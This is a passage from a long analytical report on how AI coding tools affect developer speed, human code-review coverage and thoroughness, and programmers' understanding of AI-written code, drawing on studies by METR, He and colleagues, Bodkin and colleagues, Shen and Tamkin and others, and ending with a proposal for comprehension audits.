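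Even if writing took no time, the team would produce only 1.67 times as much per hour of work. Newman and colleagues cite a company that ordered its staff to double their output. A team with these figures could not do that through faster writing alone. It would have to spend at least one hour less per change on checking or on the other work.

Checking may not stay at three hours, though. If AI writes five times as fast but the code is longer or less familiar, checking could take more time, and at 6.2 hours it would cancel the whole gain. If people halve their checking to 1.5 hours, the total falls to 5.3 hours and the speedup rises to 1.89, more than instant writing could achieve with full checking. Once writing is fast, a team under pressure can therefore save more time by spending less of it on checks than by using an even faster model. Whether that does harm depends on how the team saves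 the time. Better tests might find the same errors in half the time, but people who read half as much code would probably miss more of them.

The table also assumes that people can move freely from writing to checking. If a few senior staff do all the reviewing and are already busy, faster writing only lengthens their queue. Demirer and colleagues use a model closer to this situation. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at the next stage, as an elasticity of substitution, and get 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI output is worthless without matching human effort, so 0.25 means that it can replace very little of that effort. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of a stage is:

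Y = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the output arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort, and the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling X with H unchanged raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited X raises it by only 26%. The exact limit depends on the assumed weights, but Y has a limit whenever the elasticity is below one and H is fixed.

### How far people misjudge their own speed

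Before starting, the 16 developers in METR's trial forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually added 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

The developers were wrong about whether AI helped overall, but their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the real times at about 0.6. They could also tell which tasks suited AI better, as there was no slowdown on the tasks where they expected it to help most. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM's Antonia Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully explain the gap. One possibility is that people mistake ease for speed. Some participants said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

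The gap is a reason to be careful with surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, but they put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, most of whom would know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

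AI companies use similar surveys to track their own progress. According to METR, the surveys Anthropic published with two of its Claude Opus models had fewer than 20 respondents each, and a later one was a poll of 130 people on Slack.

METR knows of no study besides its 2025 trial that compared people's own estimates of AI's effect on their speed with the measured effect. The trial shows that experienced developers can sincerely report a speedup when they have slowed down. It had only 16 participants and used models from early 2025, so it can't show how large the error is today. If AI now does save time, many people may be right that it helps and wrong only about how much.

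How accurately people estimate their time also doesn't show how well they understand the code. Someone can lose track of time during a long exchange with an AI and still know exactly what the resulting code does. METR asked its developers how long they took and whether they read the code, but did not test what they understood of it. Testing that requires an experiment in which people answer questions about the code, find its errors or change it later.

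## What happens to human review when AI multiplies the changes to be read

The company that ordered its staff to double their output with AI also gave researchers access to its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks how much the volume of code changes grew there and how reviewers responded, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

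### A company with most things in its favour

The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company is young and pays for AI tools without limits on use. It also has many new repositories, where adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the rise was 12%, which could be due to chance. The researchers (He and colleagues) chose the company because large gains should appear there if anywhere, and they treat its gains as an upper bound. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

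A public target for merged pull requests may increase output, but it also gives everyone a reason to approve changes quickly, so the thoroughness of review may have fallen more there than at a company without a target.

To estimate how much of the growth came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer with the same person's earlier months. Developers adopted AI tools at different times, and 113 never did, so the researchers could use people without AI to estimate what else was changing output. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. Its basic equation is:

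log(y) = α + β × Adopted + γ × Post + ε

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, and α is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used an AI tool and 0 otherwise. Post is 1 in the months after the email, so γ measures any shift that affected everyone, and ε is everything else. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, while colleagues without AI go from 20 to 22. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18, a gain of about 18%.

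The basic equation gives a gain in output of about 42% from adoption, and a stricter version with a separate term for each month gives 22%. Output also kept rising as people used the tools more. The researchers' main estimate is that a developer at the April 2026 level of use produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as before. Two other methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant by the usual standard. The raw number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

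This design applies to output, but the review figures are mostly company-wide trends, so other changes in the same months may have contributed to them. One check connects them more closely to AI. After individual developers adopted AI, their approvals without comments rose faster than their reviews with comments.

### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median request grew from 35 to 61 lines, still short by the old advice on review size, so the reviewers' main problem was the number of requests.

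The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the table converts these shares to counts, with the starting total set to 100. He and colleagues do not report these counts, which are calculated from their published shares.

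| Kind of review | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People at the company commented on more pull requests than before, although the share they commented on almost halved. The number that no one besides the author had reviewed rose ninefold, to 99. At least half of these had an AI review, because only 16% of all pull requests lacked one.

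The calculation assumes that all the starting figures describe the same months. The paper measures growth in volume from January to April 2025 but does not date the starting shares. The starting counts are therefore less certain than the end counts of 99 and 65, which don't depend on those shares. Among merged requests, the share receiving substantive review had peaked at about 48% before the order to double output. If the starting share were 48% instead of 39%, the number of substantively reviewed requests would have grown only 1.4 times.

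The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so on average each reviewer substantively reviewed between 0.9 and 1.1 times as many requests as before and silently approved about 1.9 times as many. The researchers also counted reviews per person directly and found that the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while that person's silent approvals roughly doubled. These counts are consistent both with people having a fixed amount of time for careful review and quickly approving the rest, and with a rise in simple changes that need no comment.

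Waiting times suggest that review capacity was limited. Before the volume of requests rose sharply, the slowest tenth of substantively reviewed requests took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging or closing. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged requests, the same threshold peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped substantive review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around careful human review rather than speeding up that review.

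This also helps reconcile their results with Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews grew longer and drew more comments after firms adopted agents. If easy changes skip review, the remaining reviews will be longer on average, even as a smaller share of changes is reviewed.

### Why steady revert rates are weak reassurance

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. If thinner review had let many more serious errors through, the share of reverts should have risen.

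He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair AI-written changes. In the week after merging one, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging a change not written by AI. But the author was 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, which suggests people who merge AI-written work are busier in general. After adjustment, the difference between the two was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

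The researchers interpret this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The changes labeled as AI may be safer to begin with. A week or two is too short for many defects to surface, and counting reverts misses outages and code that is hard to maintain. There is also no data on which files each change touched, so a later fix may be unrelated to the earlier request. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers would keep it high. It fell from 91% to 85%, so the company was not merging everything, but authors may have abandoned some of the requests themselves.

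Even a real effect might be too small to see in reverts. Assuming a detection rate of one half, as in the experiments from before AI, the formula for escaped defects gives a rough estimate that the fall in coverage from 89% to 68% raises escaped defects per change by about 19%. Reverts record only the errors that someone noticed and chose to undo, so a rise of that size could easily fail to show up in them. Because volume tripled, the same calculation gives about 3.7 times as many escaped defects in total.

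That estimate assumes that AI-written changes contain as many defects as other changes, and that reviewers who approve without commenting read as carefully as those who comment. It also leaves out the defects that AI reviewers catch, so it is too pessimistic by an amount that depends on how many they catch.

### Coverage in open-source AI projects

Results from public repositories are less uniform. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run prominent AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as AI-assisted if its commits carried a tool's signature, it came from an agent's account, or its branch had a name typical of agents. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests met at least one of these criteria. The true share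 is higher because many tools leave no trace, so the group "without detected AI use" surely contains AI-written code.

Human coverage stayed close to 80% throughout for requests without detected AI use. It was usually lower for AI-assisted requests, with a median gap of about eight percentage points. But the gap disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. With that weighting, both groups had 78% coverage in June 2026.

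An invented example shows how this can happen. One project has 20 contributors, reviews 80% of all requests, and merges 1,000 ordinary requests and 100 AI-assisted ones. Another has one contributor, reviews 40% of all requests, and merges 100 of each kind. Neither project treats the two kinds differently, but when their requests are pooled, 76% of the ordinary ones get a review and only 60% of the AI-assisted ones do. When each project is weighted by its number of contributors, both figures are 78%. The gap's disappearance after weighting therefore suggests that AI-assisted work is concentrated in busy projects that review less of everything, rather than that reviewers ignore it because AI was involved.

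The low figures come from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. By the study's monthly counts, the accounts produced 15% of merged requests in June but 39% of those no other person reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and did not check what they submitted, so some of the requests may be routine automated updates that need little review.

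In the same tables, review coverage across all repositories and accounts fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter studied, it rose from 76% to 78%, while the number of merged requests grew about 1.5 times. (These totals are calculated from the published monthly figures.) Most of the overall fall therefore came from repositories outside this group, not from long-standing projects reviewing a smaller share of their changes.

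Established projects kept up coverage when volume rose by half, but the company's coverage fell when volume tripled. Open-source maintainers are also freer to leave requests unmerged than a company with a merge target. Across the whole sample, the share of requests merged within eight weeks fell from 75% to 57%. Part of that drop may reflect the changing mix of repositories, and submitters may have withdrawn some requests, but it suggests that much of the extra volume was never merged.

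### Whether fewer comments mean less attention

Coverage held up in many of these projects, but reviewers commented much less per line. In early 2024, they wrote about four line-specific comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for requests without detected AI use and 36% for AI-assisted ones. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reduced attention.

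Most of the decline comes from longer pull requests. The table separates length from the number of comments. Its first two rows are calculated from the study's totals.

| Per reviewed pull request | Early 2024, no detected AI | June 2026, no detected AI | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments on specific lines | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

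Comments per request fell by about a quarter, while requests grew in size by 65% without detected AI use and more than doubled with it. Reviewers also left as many comments on an AI-assisted request as on any other. Reviewers' attention therefore fell modestly if measured per request, but by more than half if measured per line. The per-line measure is more relevant to defects if each added line is equally likely to contain one. That is doubtful here, because the line counts include generated files that nobody would normally read, and AI tends to write longer code for the same task.

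Fewer comments could have other innocent explanations. An AI reviewer or a formatting tool may have fixed small problems before any person looked. The counts exclude review summaries and anything people discussed in a chat or a meeting. Better code would also attract fewer comments, which is the same ambiguity as in the Cisco study.

Still, none of these explanations makes it likely that people read 772 lines as closely as they used to read 366. That would have taken about twice as long per request, and the number of requests was also rising. Records of how long reviewers had each file open would help settle the question, but the study had only comments and approvals.

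### Who reviews the work of coding agents

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation, though a person's comment is not always an assessment of the code.

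That 16% is less alarming when compared with work by people. In Fregnan and colleagues' sample from before coding agents, only 12% of pull requests had a human review comment. Duma and colleagues made a better comparison by looking at repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of those written by people.

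On pull requests written by AI agents, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. Excluding those instructions and commands to other automated tools, pull requests with human participation had an average of 1.4 human comments if an agent wrote them and 2.4 if a person did. These averages were calculated from the published counts. The remaining comments include brief remarks such as "thanks" and "looks good to me", which the researchers could not reliably separate from real criticism.

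An instruction to an agent can reflect careful reading. A reviewer who writes "handle the empty list" has found a defect, but one who writes "fix the tests" may have seen only a warning that they failed. The study classified comments by their wording, using rules that agreed with manual labels in 96.5% of 800 cases, and did not judge how well the commenters understood the code. It also counted silent approvals as no review and did not adjust for the size of the requests. It therefore shows that human participation can stay level while its content changes, but not whether people examined agents' code less thoroughly.

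### What reviewers say about the burden

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code, and surveyed 2,590 people who had recently commented on code. The study took place at one company, almost certainly Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work and the other was an intern. The survey ran in July and August 2026, and the median respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week.

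Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The table shows answers to more specific questions. For the last two columns, the researchers asked roughly 240 to 320 people per question to compare the present with the time before AI-assisted authoring.

| Reviewer's experience | Happens at least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
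|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Found code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Request was merged without their review | 15% | 19% | 14% |

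Some problems became less common. Reviewers reported fewer descriptions with missing context, presumably because AI readily writes descriptions. They also reported fewer repeated mistakes and fewer authors who failed to address comments. The small rise in requests merged without a wanted review could be due to chance. Respondents did not blame AI for every problem, which makes their complaints more credible.

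In interviews, one developer said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review", and another said that many colleagues approve requests as a formality. A third said they had lost the patience to read line by line. In the survey, 56% said that review drained them more than before. Several interviewees used to read a trusted colleague's code less rigorously. That no longer works when they can't tell how much of the code the colleague wrote or checked, so one of them now reviews every request as closely as an intern's.

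People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The survey relies on memory and self-assessment, and its response rate was low. But developers know when they have cut a review short, and logs don't record this. If 35% often review less thoroughly than they want to, at least some approvals without comments reflect a lack of time rather than satisfaction with the code.

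### The case that reviewers now ask better questions

The same survey supports a more hopeful interpretation. Respondents agreed by 71% to 14% that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and by 56% to 15% that they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. One interviewee expected automated checks on details to allow much richer human review of everything else.

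An older study by Bacchelli and Bird found more review comments on tidiness than on defects, so if software now handles tidiness, reviewers could plausibly write far fewer comments and lose little of value. One good question about whether a feature should exist may also save more trouble than ten remarks on variable names, though it counts as only one comment.

Lower coverage can also be harmless if people skip the right changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all changes are risky and contain 80% of the defects. A team that reviews every risky change and 36% of the others would review 68% of changes overall, the company's final figure. Those changes would contain 87% of the defects, almost as many as a random 89% of changes would. He and colleagues do not report how the company decided which requests needed a person. Only 13% of the survey respondents who described how they use AI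 for review used it to decide which requests to look at first.

Selecting changes this way also requires knowing which ones are risky, and the interviews suggest this has become harder. Newman and colleagues heard about an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have changed how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. A reviewer who checked only whether the change addressed the right problem could have approved it.

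Reviewers who focus on design and intent are less likely to notice a wrong condition in an otherwise sensible change. Most of the defect comments in Bacchelli and Bird's sample concerned slips of that kind, so a person or tool still has to check for them.

Newman and colleagues describe the shift as partly forced, since reviewers turn to broad questions not only because AI clears away small problems but also because they no longer have time to read everything. The study did not compare reviewers' comments before and after the shift, so the 71% measures what people believe about their reviewing, not whether their questions improved. Questions about intent also depend on an author who can answer them. One interviewee described asking authors why they had made a choice and being told that the AI had made it and they had left it that way.

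## How well people understand code that an AI wrote for them

Reviewers depend on authors to explain their choices, so it matters how much people learn about a program when they prompt for it instead of writing it. Five experiments published since late 2025, each with 15 to 54 participants, examined what people understand after working with AI. Their results differed, partly because they tested different kinds of understanding.

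### How researchers test understanding

Researchers can't observe comprehension directly, so they set tasks that should be easier for someone who understands the code. The examples below are for an invented program that calculates customer discounts.

| Test | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | "What would happen to a new customer's order without this line?" | Anything the researchers didn't ask about, and some lucky guesses |
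| Recall | "Which of these two versions is in your program?" | People can remember code they don't understand, or understand it again after one reading |
| Planted changes | The researcher turns "more than" into "at least", and the participant looks for the change | Whether the person would have looked without knowing that something was wrong |
| Later modification | "Add a discount for students" | A tidy program is easy to extend, even for someone who barely knows it |

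Researchers also ask people to rate their own understanding. This is cheap, but someone who has overlooked a problem may give a high rating.

### An experiment with planted errors

Researchers long had little reason to test whether programmers understood their own code, because the programmers had written it themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, checked an earlier survey of 95 comprehension experiments and found none that tested this. Their own experiment had 35 participants, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers.

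The study used three small Java programming tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program without AI, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's results across conditions. They varied the order and which task went with which condition. Participants thought the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no special reason to study their programs. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests before the participant could move on.

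An experimenter then planted small errors, called mutations, that still let the code compile, such as a reversed condition or a plus sign turned into a minus. Participants searched for four mutations in each of their own two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order, and the participants' experience and skill.

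| | Code they wrote | Code they generated with AI | Code they had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per mutation | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code an AI had generated for them less well than code they had written, but much better than code they had never seen. An AI had also produced two of the three unseen solutions, so the difference between generated and unseen code probably doesn't come from the style of AI-written code. Prompting for a program, testing it and getting it to work seems to teach people a good deal about it. A colleague who reviews the program starts with a description and somebody else's code, which is closer to the unseen condition.

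The advantage of generated over unseen code is also more certain than that of self-written over generated code. Participants took 52% less time per mutation with generated code than with unseen code, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. They took an estimated 22% less time with self-written code than with generated code, with a p-value of 0.043, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be tiny or substantial. Participants missed 16 of 140 mutations in code they had written and 28 of 140 in code they had generated.

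Memory may explain much of this gap. Participants said they found 59% of the mutations in self-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in generated code. Developers who return to a program after six months will have forgotten much of it whether or not they wrote it, so the advantage of having written it could shrink. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension, but they point out that people who rated their understanding higher also found mutations faster.

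The small tasks and weak AI model limit how far the experiment's results apply to current work. Each task required only one method, a short named block of code. For data protection, the researchers ran the model on their own hardware. They used a compressed version of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off, which was far weaker than the leading models of 2026. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials. Participants often had to supply context or correct mistakes, which may have taught them how the program worked. A stronger model would give them less reason to examine the code, but it might also write code closer to what they expect, which would be easier to follow.

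For programs this small, the loss of understanding added little time. AI cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, while the later search took only 30 seconds longer. At that rate, a programmer would have to return to the code about twenty times to lose the time saved. This comparison leaves out the extra errors people missed, and nobody has made it for a large system, where navigation takes much longer.

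Participants were slower to find mutations when more of their final code came from the AI, and when more of the words in their prompts came straight from the task description. The combination was associated with a further slowdown. This analysis was exploratory, and participants chose how to use the chat, so those who delegated most may have differed in other ways.

Many participants didn't notice a difference in how well they understood the two programs. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both, 18 gave the same rating, 12 rated the one they wrote themselves higher, and 3 rated the generated one higher. In the interviews afterwards, though, everyone agreed that they generally understand generated code less well. Ten admitted to checking it only superficially. One of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

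### Learning a new library with AI

Developers also need knowledge they can carry from one program to the next. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 people, mostly professional or freelance developers, who were new to Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write full solutions. Everyone could search the web and had 35 minutes for two tasks, followed by a quiz without AI.

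The group with AI did worse on the quiz. *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the trial, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 (p = 0.010), which is about 15%, although it also calls this a 17% difference. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. All of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

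The gap was largest for questions about debugging, probably because people without AI had more practice. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and had to solve them on their own. If this holds more widely, developers who learn a tool through AI will be weakest at debugging, the skill they most need for checking AI's work. However, the breakdown by question type is weaker evidence than the overall result because it was not part of the registered plan.

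Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six patterns.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
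| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then delegated the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so the effort that helps seems to be thinking about the code.

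These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach. Someone who asks good questions about concepts may be a better or more curious programmer who would have scored well anyway. The table suggests that people can use AI without learning less, but confirming this would require a trial that assigns people to these approaches.

The trial was limited because it lasted about an hour, the researchers told people to work as fast as they could, and nobody needed Trio for their job. One researcher works at Anthropic and the other did the work in a fellowship programme there. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so the result runs against its commercial interest.

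### Changing an existing codebase

Much programming consists of adding features to code that other people wrote. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students a sports web application of about 3,800 lines. Each student had up to 30 minutes to add one feature without AI, then up to 30 minutes to add a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into the code editor. After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the application, such as which files a new error message would affect or what would happen if a certain block of code were removed.

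With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but their comprehension scores did not improve significantly. The students whose performance improved most with Copilot did not improve significantly more in comprehension. Everyone did the task without Copilot first, so they had spent more time with the application by the second quiz. That should have raised their scores, although tiredness may have lowered them. Because the order was fixed, the study can't separate the effect of Copilot from the effects of familiarity and tiredness.

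Students who understood more switched from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times as often as those who understood less. Qiao and colleagues call this a verification loop and suggest that checking helps people understand. The reverse is also plausible, since a student who already understands the application will know what to inspect.

In an experiment with 21 participants, Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) found no major difference in comprehension, on average, between working with and without AI, according to Oertel and colleagues. However, developers who let the AI direct the work did well while they had it but struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to a new task.

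### Coding agents compared with a limited chatbot

The tools in these studies still left people with a lot of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent, which does more of the work. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used the agent, and half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an older model.

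The control group used a chatbot because people assigned to work without AI often use it anyway. About a quarter to a third of them did so in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. With a chatbot control group, however, the experiment compares two kinds of AI help and doesn't measure how either compares with working without AI.

Students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time. They then answered twelve questions about their own code without looking at it, apart from any snippets in the questions. Another AI model had tailored the questions to each student's program.

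| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and page elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students who used the agent picked their own code out of two snippets only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet they predicted the effect of a change as well as the other group did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions were too easy, or that people who work with an agent learn how the website behaves but not how the code produces that behaviour. The second explanation would matter for review, because an author could describe a change correctly without knowing whether its code has a hidden flaw.

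Part of the gap may come from the length of the programs. The agent group's JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group, so its members had more code to remember. The chatbot group also answered questions only about the features they had attempted. The comprehension gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how complete the games were.

In the final test, students had to add features to their own games using only the limited chatbot. The group that had used the agent scored about four percentage points higher, but the confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so there was no clear difference. The researchers' model splits this result into two effects that nearly cancel. Starting from a better game added about 18 points, and understanding it less well took away about 20. This split is less reliable than the overall comparison because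 the researchers assigned students to tools but not to levels of understanding.

The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who accepted them by simply sending the next prompt averaged 62%. Reviewing the edits may have helped somewhat, but the students who reviewed carefully also had more background knowledge, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Students recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it; one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

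### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | AI compared with | What they tested | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Writing the code alone | Finding errors in one's own program | Somewhat worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 mostly professional or freelance developers | No AI | Knowledge of a new library | Worse |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | No AI | Knowledge of an existing application | No significant change |
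| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 people | No AI | Comprehension and transfer | No major difference |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 computer science students | Limited chatbot | Knowledge of one's own program | Much worse on three of four question types |

The losses in understanding are clearest where AI did work that would have taught people what they were tested on. People remember details of programs they write, so students who let an agent write a program had trouble recognising it. Similarly, people learn how Trio works by solving errors in it. In Qiao's study, by contrast, other people had written nearly all of the application in both conditions, so using Copilot replaced less learning.

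People within each experiment also delegated different amounts. In four of the five experiments, the participants who handed over the most, or inspected the least, tended to understand less. Alakmeh and colleagues saw a similar split between kinds of users. Two studies could find different averages because one had more people who asked questions and the other had more who pasted in the task. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to a way of using the same tool, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

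The studies that found no difference are too small to show that using AI doesn't harm understanding. An experiment with two groups of ten people would miss a gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's about two-thirds of the time.

Only Shen and Tamkin's trial is mainly about working developers, and more than half of its participants had at least seven years of coding experience. The group with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, though some of these subgroups were tiny. Oertel and colleagues included professionals but reported one result for the whole sample. The strongest evidence about agents comes from students who built a small game for course credit. Professionals have more skill at understanding code, but they also work on much larger systems and face more pressure to move on to the next task. None of these published experiments tested how well professionals understand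 production code that a current agent wrote for them.

### Cognitive debt and lost skill

Software developers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that save time now but make later work harder. Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in 1992. Similarly, cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to work on it. Oertel and colleagues note that researchers use the term loosely. Some apply it to one person's knowledge of a program and others to a team's shared knowledge, while a 2025 study of essay writing used it for weaker mental engagement among people who wrote with ChatGPT.

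The size of the debt depends on what work people later need to do on the code. Suppose an agent rewrites a company's billing system and nobody on the team can explain how refunds now work. The tests pass and customers are happy, so the gap causes no trouble until a refund goes wrong or the tax rules change. Then someone has to work out what the code does before changing it. If the company retires the system first, nobody ever has to do that work.

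Losing skill is a different problem from cognitive debt. The billing team may no longer understand one system but still be able to read code, trace an error and judge a design. They can relearn the system with a few days of study. A developer who has lost those skills would struggle with every system and need practice to recover. Skill loss also makes cognitive debt harder to reduce, because people need those skills to rebuild their understanding.

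The experiments by Oertel and Balepur measure knowledge of a particular program. Shen and Tamkin's trial comes closer to measuring skill, but it shows people failing to gain new knowledge, not losing what they already had. Two other studies look at skill over repeated practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with AI help on request, and then without it again. Those who had requested help did worse in the last phase. Making help easier to get also led people to ask for it more often.

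*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, a practice style that the researchers link to reliance on AI was associated with slower growth in skill. It found no such association among users linked to the teams of two major contests, the ICPC and the IOI. The researchers think that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. The data are observational, and solving contest puzzles differs from maintaining software. Neither study shows that experienced programmers lose their ability to review code, but both give reason to look for such a loss.

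### Comprehension audits as a proposed test

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test this kind of understanding at AI companies. Independent auditors would study a piece of work, then hold a meeting of up to about ninety minutes with the team responsible for it. The team could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The team would get little notice, so that nobody could cram, and the auditors would judge what its members had understood when they approved the work.

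For each important aspect, at least one member of the team would have to be able to give an adequate answer. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field knows. The grades would be pass, conditional pass and failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work until the team had filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the unit could be suspended from releasing anything. Teams could appeal, and the results would not count against individuals in performance reviews.

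Auditors could examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − f. If the outcomes are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

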